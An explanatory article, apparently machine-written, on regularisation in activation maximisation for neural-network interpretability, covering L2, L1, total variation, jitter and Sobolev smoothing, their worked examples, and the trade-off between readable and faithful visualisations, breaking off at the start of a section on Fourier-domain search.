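# Penalty terms in activation maximisation: how norm and similarity regularisers make optimised inputs readable, and what they cost in faithfulness

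## What activation maximisation is and why it needs a penalty

Activation maximisation is a way to study a trained neural network by constructing an input that makes a chosen part of it, called the unit, respond as strongly as possible. The unit may be a single neuron, a channel of an image network (one feature detector repeated across the picture) or the score a classifier gives to a class such as "bell pepper". The unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Researchers also call the method feature visualisation when they use it to produce an image or text for a person to inspect.

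*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the method to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. The direct counterpart for an artificial network is to run a large dataset through it and keep the maximally activating examples, the real images that excite the unit most. But the dataset may lack the informative image, and a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Activation maximisation avoids both problems by building the input from scratch, but without a penalty the result can be hard to read.

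Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its inputs; here the weights stay frozen and the input changes. The search starts from an image x of random pixels and computes the gradient of the activation a(x), which holds one number per pixel: how fast the activation would rise if that pixel grew slightly brighter. It then adds a small multiple η of the gradient to the image,

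x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the length of x, rescaling the image after every step to the average length ρ of the images in the dataset. The first layer shows why some such limit is necessary. There the activation is w·x plus a constant, so a brighter copy of a good pattern always scores higher and no maximum exists. With the length fixed, the maximum is x = ρw/‖w‖, the neuron's own weights drawn as a picture. No such formula exists for deeper units, yet on 28×28 handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural images most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. On 20×20 patches the search no longer settled on one answer, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

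Later work mostly replaced the fixed length with a term that the search weighs against the activation:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

The regulariser, or penalty term, R(x) is large for inputs the researcher regards as implausible, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. At a smooth maximum, the gradient of the activation a equals λ times the gradient of R, so the effects of the unit and the penalty cancel, and the finished image depends on both.

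### Why the bare search returns noise

With λ at zero, Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an image classifier, and got high-frequency noise (intensity that jumps from pixel to pixel). The network classified the noise as a bell pepper, but no person would. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual products as "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and common motifs copied over the image without global structure. According to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a long enough run tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the noise dominates it.

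Part of the reason is that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates from the distances between neighbouring images that 26 to 43 variables are enough to describe the collection. The estimate depends on how many neighbours are used, but even if it were a hundred times too low, real images would still lie on a thin sheet within the space of possible images. Gradient ascent can step in any direction in that space, and nearly all directions lead off the sheet.

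It does not follow that activations are high out there. For that, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, offer a mechanism that they can prove in a simple case. Suppose that all the training data lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a multiple of some training inputs, and these have no component outside the subspace. The part of the weight vector that points outside therefore keeps its random starting value for ever. These leftovers do not cancel out. If k of the m hidden neurons are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the data, the gradient in the outside directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

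√(kℓ / 2md).

With half the neurons active and nine tenths of the dimensions empty, the bound is about 0.47. It does not shrink as d grows, while the length of a typical input grows like √d, so a step that is small relative to the image can change the output a lot. The theorem covers two-layer networks and exactly flat data. Real data are only roughly flat. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 values each, 98 linear components account for 90% of the variance.

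In deeper networks, untouched weights are probably not the only cause, because training itself seems to turn some of the gradient away from real images. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that input gradients are no better aligned with the data than random at initialisation, align with it quickly in the first steps of training, and then become less aligned as the network fits its labels more closely.

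None of this explains why the result should be *high-frequency* noise in particular. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause lies in the first layer, whose filters detect edges and blobs of colour. The five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency ones averaged 5.4. For both kinds to influence the next layer, the connections from the high-frequency filters may have to be larger, and the gradient passes back through those larger connections, which amplifies fine detail. Olah and colleagues instead point to the operations that shrink an image on its way through the network, each of which adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports a result that fits this second explanation. In early layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a naive search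 gave clear patterns without the full set of regularisers, while in a deeper layer every search that began from random noise ended in noise. The layers differ in more than depth, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Noise of this sort is closely related to adversarial inputs, which someone has built or altered so that a network responds strongly, or wrongly, where a person sees no reason for it. In a well-known case, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a school bus as "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes such inputs as low-probability "pockets" that optimisation finds efficiently but random sampling around an example seldom finds. Activation maximisation without a penalty is this kind of optimisation, starting from random pixels instead of a photograph.

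### Four ways to steer the search

A penalty in the objective lowers the score of some inputs without ruling any out. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. A sharp edge can still appear in the result if it raises the activation by more than it adds to the penalty.

The researcher can also leave the objective alone and modify the image after each step. Yosinski and colleagues write the update as

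x ← r(x + η ∂a(x)/∂x),

where r returns a slightly more regular version of whatever it receives, such as a blurred copy. Some operations are penalties in another form: shrinking all pixels by a fixed percentage amounts to a gradient step on the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values. Others correspond to no function R at all, which makes this approach more general than the first. It also makes the result harder to interpret, since there may be no stated quantity that the final image maximises.

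A hard constraint is a rule that the optimised input must satisfy, even if breaking it would increase the activation. Erhan and colleagues used one when they fixed the input's length. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) blurs and jitters the image, takes a gradient step, and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Only the clipping is a hard constraint, because it guarantees that every pixel in the finished image is within range, while the blurring removes detail that the gradient keeps putting back. Constraints taken from real data do not always help. Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they confined their digit images to the valid range of pixel values.

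The last approach is a change of variables, in which the researcher describes the image by a different set of numbers and runs gradient ascent on those. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which searches for images that maximise a predicted brain response, represents the image as a sum of waves (the Fourier domain), and this favours smooth patterns. Such a change keeps every image available and alters only the path the search takes. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it merely speeds up the search or also changes which of many local maxima the search reaches, but it seemed to reduce the noise when every other regulariser was off. A more drastic change replaces the pixels with the input code h of a generator G, a second network that turns codes into realistic images. The objective becomes a(G(h)) − λR(h), and in the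 version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, h has 4,096 entries. This change of variables also acts as a hard constraint, because the search can reach only images that G can produce.

### The penalty as a prior

All four can express an assumption about which inputs are plausible, made before anyone consults the network. Probability theory calls this a prior, and the link to the penalty is exact in one case. Let y stand for the event that the network assigns the input to a given class. By Bayes' rule,

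log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) + constant.

If a(x) is the log-probability log p(y|x), then maximising a(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image given the class, under the prior p(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)). Nguyen and colleagues use this interpretation to classify earlier methods. An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. A search with no penalty has a uniform prior, under which television static is as likely as a photograph.

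The probabilistic interpretation is only an analogy for a hidden neuron's raw activation, because the activation is not a log-probability. The scales of the activation and of λ are both arbitrary, and in practice researchers tune λ until the images look good. A penalty can also be useful even if it models real images poorly. For example, the most probable image under the Gaussian prior is the average image, which is a featureless blur.

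### Directions, embeddings and latents

The unit can also be a combination of neurons. A layer's activations form a vector, and Olah and colleagues treat each neuron as an axis of the activation space and each combination of neurons as a direction in it. Gradient ascent can maximise the activation along a direction as easily as along an axis.

An embedding is a vector that represents an input, or the function that produces the vector. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) describes an image embedding as a map from raw pixels to a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Language models begin by looking up an embedding for each word or piece of a word. Gradient ascent can adjust these embeddings because they vary continuously, unlike the words themselves.

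Researchers often compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between a layer's activations and a direction that stands for a concept such as "boat", and reports that maximising similarity alone often produces high-frequency artefacts. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so these artefacts are not simply the result of an objective that can grow without limit.

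A sparse autoencoder is a second network that encodes a layer's activations as a list of numbers, most of them zero for any one input, and approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. Researchers use latents because a single neuron or channel often responds to several unrelated things. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, maximising one raw channel produced a jumble of eyes, paws, fur and feathers, while maximising one latent produced human figures from several random starts.

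### Readability and faithfulness

Readability is how easily a person can recognise what an optimised input shows. Faithfulness is how well the input reflects what the unit responds to, rather than the effect of the regulariser. Methods for explaining single predictions differ in a similar way. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) note in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that some aim at explanations that people find sensible and others at mathematical measures of faithfulness.

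An optimised image can be readable without being faithful to the unit, because a prior can produce a recognisable picture by itself. As λ grows, the optimum moves towards whatever the prior rates highest, and the unit stops influencing the result. A generator that could draw only photographs would return a photograph even for a unit with random weights. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran into a mild form of this problem. They started each search from an image that Stable Diffusion had generated while they amplified the unit. For the latent that gave human figures, searching at one stage of the generating process returned plain images that resembled the starting image, with an activation of 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best stage. While tuning the starting images, they also saw a house-like structure for one channel, then found the same structure for unrelated channels with the same random seed.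 Someone who had looked only at the first channel might well have labelled it a house detector. They judged all their images by eye, since the field has no accepted measure of readability.

Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about powerful priors, but they also have evidence that a strong prior need not hide what the network has learned, at least for colour. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped and visualised it through a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The resulting images had the swapped colours.

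Dropping the prior does not guarantee faithfulness either. An unpenalised optimum is accurate only in the narrow sense that the unit responds to it. Most people who ask what a unit responds to mean the inputs the network meets in use, and an adversarial pattern far from all of those is little evidence about them. The jumble of animal parts drove its channel to 14.3, where the normal range is 3 to 5. Readable images can have the same problem. An optimised image of clean diagonal strokes drove its latent to 10.6, against a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, and later tests suggest that networks process even recognisable optimised images differently from photographs.

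## The L2 penalty and the removal of pixels that contribute little

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to a classifier of ImageNet photographs, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the length of the image. Simonyan and colleagues let the length vary and subtracted an L2 penalty, so that the search maximises

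a(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where a(x) is the score of a class and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. They do not report the λ they used.

The L2 penalty pulls pixel values toward zero, so its effect depends on what zero represents. The network had been trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an input of zero represented the average photograph rather than black. The search started from zero, and the average was added back to the result. In a network that takes pixel values from 0 to 1, the same penalty would favour black.

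The resulting images show several aspects of a class at once, though Yosinski and colleagues later called them only "slightly discernible". *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the typical image produced with an L2 penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. Such images activate the class strongly but often look unnatural.

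Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw class score, not the class probability. The probability comes from the softmax formula, which divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so a search can raise it just by lowering the scores of other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less distinct. Nguyen and colleagues suspect a numerical cause. The gradient of the probability contains the probability itself as a factor. With 1,000 classes at roughly equal scores, that factor is about 0.001, so a λ that suits raw scores would be about a thousand times too strong at the start of the search. The logarithm of the probability has no such factor and works well in practice. It is also the version for which the penalty is exactly a prior. A drawback of raw scores is that an image that maximises "hartebeest" will probably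 excite "impala" too, because the two animals look alike.

### What a step on the penalty does

The gradient of λ‖x‖² is 2λx. A step of size η on the whole objective is therefore

x ← x + η(∂a/∂x − 2λx) = (1 − 2ηλ)x + η ∂a/∂x.

Each step multiplies the current image by 1 − 2ηλ and adds the new gradient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the factor is 0.9, and a pixel that no longer affects the unit loses 65% of its value in ten steps. This removes one kind of noise, the remains of a random starting image in pixels that don't affect the activation. In *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018) add fresh random noise at every step to sample many images instead of one. Without the penalty, their samples for a classifier of handwritten digits were noisy, because pixels with no bearing on the chosen digit took random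 values.

The search comes to rest where the two terms balance:

x* = (1/2λ) ∂a/∂x.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the finished image, x*, is proportional to the gradient of the activation at x*, so a pixel's distance from the average shows how fast the activation would change if that pixel changed. For a first-layer unit, the image is again the unit's weights, as it was when Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's length, and Jiang and colleagues use this to check their method. They argue that other regularisers distort this pixel-by-pixel meaning, which is a point in favour of L2. But the gradient describes the network only near x*, which may be unlike any photograph.

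For example, a unit with three input pixels might have activation a = w·x, with weights w = (3, 1, 0.1) and each pixel ranging from −1 to 1. Without a penalty, every pixel goes to its upper limit, which gives x = (1, 1, 1) and a = 4.1, so the weakest pixel looks as important as the strongest. With an L2 penalty and λ = 1.5, each pixel equals its weight divided by 2λ, which gives x = (1, 0.33, 0.03) and a = 3.34. The pixel values are now proportional to the weights, but the activation is about a fifth lower.

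This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior under which each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). For λ = 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.58. A typical image drawn from this prior looks like television static, because the prior contains no information about how neighbouring pixels are related. Two images with the same L2 norm are equally probable under it, even if one is a photograph and the other is noise.

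### Why L2 alone leaves the noise in place

That indifference has a strong consequence for networks in which a(cx) = c·a(x) for every positive c, so that doubling the contrast of the input doubles the activation. Any network of weighted sums and ReLUs (a ReLU passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero) behaves like this if it has no biases, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. Substitute x = y/λ in the objective:

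a(y/λ) − λ‖y/λ‖² = [a(y) − ‖y‖²] / λ.

On the right, λ appears only as a divisor, and dividing a function by a positive constant does not move its maxima. The best y and every local maximum at which a search might stop are therefore the same for every λ. The image x is the same y at a different contrast. Doubling λ halves the contrast, so the images look identical once their brightness is rescaled for display.

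If a noise pattern scores highest at one value of λ, it scores highest at all of them. The random leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues analysed are an example. The network responds to noise in those directions, so the gradient keeps restoring it as the penalty shrinks it. L2 removes only noise that doesn't affect the unit's activation.

Real networks have biases, so λ can change the pattern. For example, a unit with two inputs might have the activation a = x₁ + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 1), where the second input has no effect until it exceeds 1. At λ = 0.5 the best input is (1, 3), and the second input supplies 6 of the total activation of 7. At λ = 1 the best input is (0.5, 0). A heavy penalty can therefore hide whatever the unit detects only at high contrast. The penalty does not distinguish noise from meaningful patterns, so if the high-contrast input were the meaningful one, a stronger penalty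 would remove it and keep the noise.

### Decay, blur and two kinds of clipping

Yosinski and colleagues started from the same penalty and added three operations to reduce faults that it leaves. They applied these operations directly to the image after each gradient step. Their network was a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and its inputs were 227 × 227 pixel images with the average image subtracted.

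Decay multiplies the image by 1 − θ. This is the L2 step from above with θ in place of 2ηλ, except that it also shrinks the gradient just added. Decay was meant to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

The second operation, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Unlike decay, which weakens coarse and fine patterns equally, blur mainly weakens fine ones. A single blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel removes about 99% of a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, but only 5% of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Blurring repeatedly with a narrow kernel has the same effect as blurring once with a wider one, so Yosinski and colleagues could save time by blurring only every few steps. Adding a total variation penalty to the objective has a similar effect to blurring.

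Even an image with small, smoothly varying pixel values has some pattern everywhere, because almost every pixel has a non-zero gradient and can add a little to the activation. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to show only the main object, so they set the least important pixels to zero. One version ranks pixels by their norm, the length of the vector of red, green and blue values, and sets those below a chosen percentile to zero.

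The other version ranks them by contribution, the amount by which the activation would change if the pixel were zero. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the network for each pixel, or 51,529 runs per step. Yosinski and colleagues used a straight-line approximation instead. If the activation changes at the rate ∂a/∂x, moving a pixel value from x to 0 changes it by about x·∂a/∂x, and a single gradient supplies the estimate for every pixel:

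contribution ≈ |Σ x·∂a/∂x|, summed over the three colour channels.

The absolute value keeps pixels that strongly lower the activation from being removed. Removing them would raise the activation, but gradient ascent is already changing them, and removing a pixel with a large effect would change the image too much for the approximation to hold.

At an exact L2 optimum, ranking pixels by norm and by contribution gives the same order, because ∂a/∂x = 2λx and a pixel's contribution is therefore 2λ times its squared norm. The rankings differ when decay is weak or absent. In the three-pixel example without a penalty, every pixel has norm 1 but the contributions are 3, 1 and 0.1, so only the contribution ranking shows which pixel to drop.

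An L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute pixel values, is the closest thing to clipping within the objective. Its gradient has the same size λ however small a pixel becomes, whereas the L2 gradient approaches zero as the pixel does. Under L1, a pixel in a linear unit stays nonzero only if its weight is larger than λ. With λ = 0.5, the three-pixel unit gives x = (1, 1, 0) and a = 4.

| Penalty on the three-pixel unit | Optimised x | Activation |
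|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 4.1 |
| L2, λ = 1.5 | (1, 0.33, 0.03) | 3.34 |
| L1, λ = 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) | 4.0 |

L2 sets each pixel's strength in proportion to its weight and removes no pixel completely. L1 removes the weak pixel and leaves the other two at full strength, although one has three times the weight of the other. L1 lowers the activation less than L2 does here, but the picture no longer shows which of the two remaining pixels matters more. Without limits on the pixel range, both of these pixels would grow without bound under L1 in this example.

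### Choosing the settings by eye

Yosinski and colleagues first varied each operation on its own, from none to strong. Each helped somewhat. Too much decay made the optimisation fail, and too much clipping made the images harder to interpret. They then generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked through them and kept four that complemented each other:

| Decay θ | Blur | Pixels cleared for small norm | Pixels cleared for small contribution |
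|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | width 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90% |

The four combinations produce different pictures of the same "gorilla" unit. For example, the one with strong decay and no blur shows fine detail, while the one that clears half the pixels by norm shows a sparse set of important regions. The unit and network are the same in all four, so the differences come from the regularisers.

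Yosinski and colleagues judged the third combination the best, and it hardly uses the L2 penalty. With θ = 0.0001, a pixel that received no further gradient would still have 90% of its value after a thousand steps, whereas with θ = 0.3 it would have 3% after ten. Unless the runs lasted many thousands of steps, the preferred pictures are probably readable because of the blur. We would expect this from the scaling argument, since blur, unlike uniform shrinking, can weaken noise relative to everything else.

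Yosinski and colleagues chose the settings for their readable results, so a recognisable gorilla is weak evidence that the method reveals what the unit has learned. The other pictures are better evidence. The researchers used the third combination for most of the other classes and for one image of every filter in the five convolutional layers, and they report that a viewer can guess the class from a set of pictures in nearly every case. This is their own impression, which they did not test with viewers, and they picked many of the published examples by hand. Still, some of the beetle pictures have structure spanning more than 100 pixels. A blur that averages over a few neighbouring pixels cannot arrange the parts of a beetle, so the arrangement must come from the network.

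One channel in the fifth layer allowed a rare check of regularised images against real input. The nine photographs that activate it most show dog faces and no flowers, but its optimised images contain hints of flowers. The channel responded to the flowers on a blanket in a live camera picture, so the regularised images correctly showed a feature it detects that was absent from the top photographs.

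Large-scale structure was not always so good. Nguyen and colleagues note that "bell pepper" images made with penalties of this kind often show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, with extra patches of skin appearing because they are easier to add by changing single pixels. The pictures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

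### Weak inputs that matter together

Shrinking or clearing weak pixels makes a picture easier to read, but a unit may depend on many weak inputs at once. Suppose a unit gives one pixel a weight of 3 and a hundred others a weight of 0.1 each, as it might for a spot on a faint texture. With all pixels at 1, the activation is 13, and the texture supplies 10 of that. An L1 penalty of 0.5 erases the texture and leaves an activation of 3. L2 with λ = 1.5 keeps the texture but dims it to a thirtieth of the spot's brightness, so it adds only 0.33. Someone looking at either picture would probably call the unit a spot detector, although most of its possible activation comes from the texture.

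Contribution clipping is also weak because it estimates the effect of removing each pixel alone, then removes thousands together. For example, a unit might saturate, with an activation of x₁ + x₂ capped at 1. When both pixels are at 1, clearing either one changes nothing, so each has a contribution of zero, but clearing both takes the activation from 1 to 0.

If clipping follows every step, a pixel set to zero may be hard to recover, because it has only one gradient step to pass a threshold set by pixels that have been growing since the search began. The early steps, when the image is still close to its random start, could therefore determine which regions appear in the final image. This follows from the form of the update, but Yosinski and colleagues do not test how often it happens.

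The blank background of a clipped image can also mislead, because the 90% setting blanks nine tenths of the picture whatever the unit responds to. If a unit responded to a bird and, more weakly, to the branch under it, clipping could leave only the bird, which would wrongly suggest that the unit ignores branches.

### L2 in recent work on sparse autoencoders

The L2 penalty is still in use. In December 2025 *SALVE* combined it with total variation to visualise sparse autoencoder latents in ResNet-18, an image classifier fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. The objective is

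φ(x) − λ_L2‖x‖² − λ_TV·TV(x),

where φ(x) is the latent's activation and TV(x) is the total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The autoencoder's encoder is linear, so φ is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the classifier's last layer before the class scores, plus a constant. At each step the procedure also pads the image, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops it back to 224 × 224. A pattern that excites the latent only in one exact position then loses its advantage.

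For the latent most strongly associated with golf balls, the search began with random noise, passed through vague circular shapes and ended with objects that had the dimpled texture of a golf ball. *SALVE* does not report the two penalty weights or compare the image with versions made without either penalty, so it doesn't show what L2 contributed. The label "golf ball" doesn't depend on the image alone, because *SALVE* had already matched latents to classes by their average activation on real photographs. Separate experiments weakened a class's main latent in the final layer's weights. For "church", this cut the class's accuracy to near zero with little effect on other classes.

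This recipe may not suit every latent, because the latents in *SALVE* can be negative and are matched to classes by the absolute value of their average. If a latent were strongly negative for a class, maximising it would produce an image of the opposite of what the class excites, so the search would have to minimise φ instead.

The autoencoder itself is trained with an L1 penalty on its latents, which has a drawback like that of L1 on pixels. *SALVE* reports that too large a weight can leave some class-specific latents inactive, while too small a weight lets several latents respond to one class. The L1 penalty therefore affects which latents can be visualised, before L2 and total variation affect how they look.

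Szokalski and Modrzejewski use a narrower squared penalty for Stable Diffusion. They optimise a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image. Most values in such codes lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder has rarely received values outside that range, so larger values come out oversaturated and overexposed. Their penalty is the average of max(0, |z| − 3)² over all values z. It is zero within the normal range, so it doesn't shrink weak values towards zero. But the best values are no longer proportional to the weights, as they are under ordinary L2. With the weights 3, 1 and 0.1 from the three-pixel example and λ = 1.5 on the sum of the penalties, the best values would be 4, 3.33 and 3.03, which are nearly equal although the largest weight is thirty times the smallest.

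Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by trying four levels of each, one group of settings at a time, on the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 latents. A light range penalty helped both. Raw channels also benefited from mild total variation and a blurred gradient, whereas latents did best with neither. The final pictures used different regularisers for the two kinds of unit, so they compare two combinations of unit and penalty. Szokalski and Modrzejewski are therefore not quite right to attribute the clearer pictures of latents to the autoencoder on the grounds that everything else is the same. Tuning each kind separately does make it less likely that raw channels look worse merely because the settings suited the latents.

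## Penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels

Total variation measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static more than a photograph with the same norm, whereas the L2 penalty is equal for both. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) for a related task called inversion, which searches for an image that reproduces the activations of a given photograph. They extended the method to activation maximisation in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015). They call the result of either search a natural pre-image, meaning a natural-looking image whose activations have some chosen property.

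For a greyscale image with pixel x_ij in row i and column j, the penalty is

TV(x) = Σ_ij [ (x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)² ]^(β/2).

The bracket compares each pixel with the one on its right and the one below it. Standard total variation has β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi mostly use β = 2. Two 4 × 4 images show what the penalty adds to L2:

| Image | Sum of squares | TV, β = 1 | TV, β = 2 |
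|---|---|---|---|
| Left half −1, right half 1 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Checkerboard of −1 and 1 | 16 | 37.5 | 96 |

Total variation is about five or six times higher for the checkerboard.

### The exponent β and the α-norm

With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions contained "spikes", isolated pixels that differed sharply from their surroundings. The spikes appear where the network samples the image during downsampling. At β = 1 the penalty depends on the size of a change but not its sharpness, so raising one pixel adds the smallest penalty when its neighbours stay unchanged. A single pixel of height 4 on a background of zeros has a penalty of 13.7. Raising its four neighbours to 1, to form a small hill, increases the penalty to 18.8. With β = 2 the penalty is 64 for the spike and only 48 for the hill, so the search spreads the change out. This removes the spikes but also blurs real edges.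 Values of β below 1 match the statistics of photographs better but make the spikes worse.

Total variation does not limit brightness, because a uniform image has a penalty of zero however bright it is. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore add an α-norm penalty,

R_α(x) = Σ |x_i|^α, with α = 6.

Doubling a pixel's value multiplies this penalty by 64, compared with 4 under L2, so the penalty is small for pixels within the normal range and large for extreme ones. In the 2015 version, the penalty applies to the length of each pixel's colour vector, which is typically about 80, and a hard constraint limits it to 160. Pixels tended to saturate when the hard constraint was used alone.

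The full search minimises R_α + TV − C·a(x)/Z, where a larger C means weaker regularisation. Mahendran and Vedaldi scale every term to be around one for a reasonable image, which let them use C = 1 for units in three different networks. The constant Z depends partly on the unit's highest activation on a set of ImageNet photographs.

### Three ways to apply the penalty

The simplest way to apply a total variation penalty is to leave it in the objective and follow its gradient. For β = 2, the gradient at each pixel is proportional to the difference between that pixel and the average of its four neighbours, so each step blurs the image slightly. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore treat Gaussian blurring after each step as a form of this penalty. For β = 1, the gradient involves dividing by the local difference,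 which is zero in flat areas, so the search requires a small added constant or a special algorithm.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) follow each step that raises the activation with a search for a nearby image with low total variation. The search uses 100 iterations of split Bregman, an algorithm that breaks a difficult minimisation into easier parts. A weight on the distance between the original and smoothed images controls the amount of smoothing. They found this separate step more flexible than a penalty in the objective and thought the pictures slightly better.

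Baust and colleagues smooth the gradient instead of the image:

x ← x + η (I − γΔ)⁻¹ ∂a/∂x.

Here I leaves an image unchanged, Δ measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours, and γ sets the amount of smoothing. The smoothed gradient is called a Sobolev gradient. An ordinary gradient is the direction that raises the activation fastest for a change of a given size, measured by the sum of squared pixel changes. If rough changes are instead counted as larger than smooth ones, the smoothed gradient is the fastest direction.

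A Sobolev filter with γ = 1 keeps 20% of the amplitude of stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, and 91% of the amplitude of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. A Gaussian blur of width 1 removes almost all of the fine stripes, which is why Sobolev filters give sharper pictures.

Fine detail can build up over steps that keep adding it if the filter smooths the gradient, but hardly at all if the filter smooths the image. Suppose the activation pushes equally hard for fine and broad stripes over 100 steps. If the filter smooths each gradient once, the fine stripes grow to 20 times the size of one unsmoothed step and the broad ones to 91 times. If the same filter smooths the whole image after every step, it keeps weakening what earlier steps added, and the totals are only 0.25 and 10.

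Baust and colleagues saw a related difference in pictures of the "king crab" class of VGG19, an image classifier. Smoothing the gradient alone gave only fine details, while smoothing the image gave both coarse and fine structure. Some of the pictures made by smoothing the image included people holding the crab, as many of the ImageNet photographs do. This detail must have come from the network, like the layout of the beetles in Yosinski and colleagues' pictures.

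### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

*Feature Visualization* groups total variation and blurring as frequency penalties, since both mainly suppress patterns that change over short distances. At β = 2, the total variation penalty is about 41 times as large for stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel as for equally strong stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Edges also contain high frequencies, so these penalties weaken them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

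Transformation robustness, which *SALVE* also uses, randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image rather than penalising fine detail directly. Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 and crop off the padding. They run their searches for 2,560 steps.

A linear unit shows why random shifts, or jitter, remove some noise. Averaging its activation over several shifts gives the same result as averaging its weights over those shifts. If the image moves by either 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability, weights that alternate between 1 and −1 average to zero, so drawing that striped pattern doesn't raise the average activation. But a unit that takes the strongest response across many positions responds to the stripes wherever they fall, so jitter doesn't remove them. *Towards Distributed Neural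 Architectures* (2025) makes the same exception for fine patterns that survive being moved. Jitter therefore suits a texture detector better than blur does if the detector tolerates shifts.

For units that are sensitive to shifts, jitter can prevent the search from finding an input that activates them strongly. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports that large shifts did not reliably produce a high activation in the neuron at the centre of a channel. It therefore used no jitter in some early layers, 4 pixels in some middle layers and the usual 16 in the rest. This made the activation values more accurate but the optimised inputs somewhat less readable.

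Researchers disagree about how much jitter adds to a smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" class. Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement over total variation alone in a very similar network. They also found blur worked as well as total variation if they added jitter and gradually reduced the blur. Baust and colleagues added jitter and several image sizes to their smoothing filters and saw no significant benefit for the "daisy" class in three networks. Each group judged the pictures by eye, and the methods differed in other ways, so it's hard to say which result is typical.

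### Searching in Fourier coordinates

Olah and colleagues also run the search in the Fourier domain, writing the image as

x = F⁻¹(s·z),

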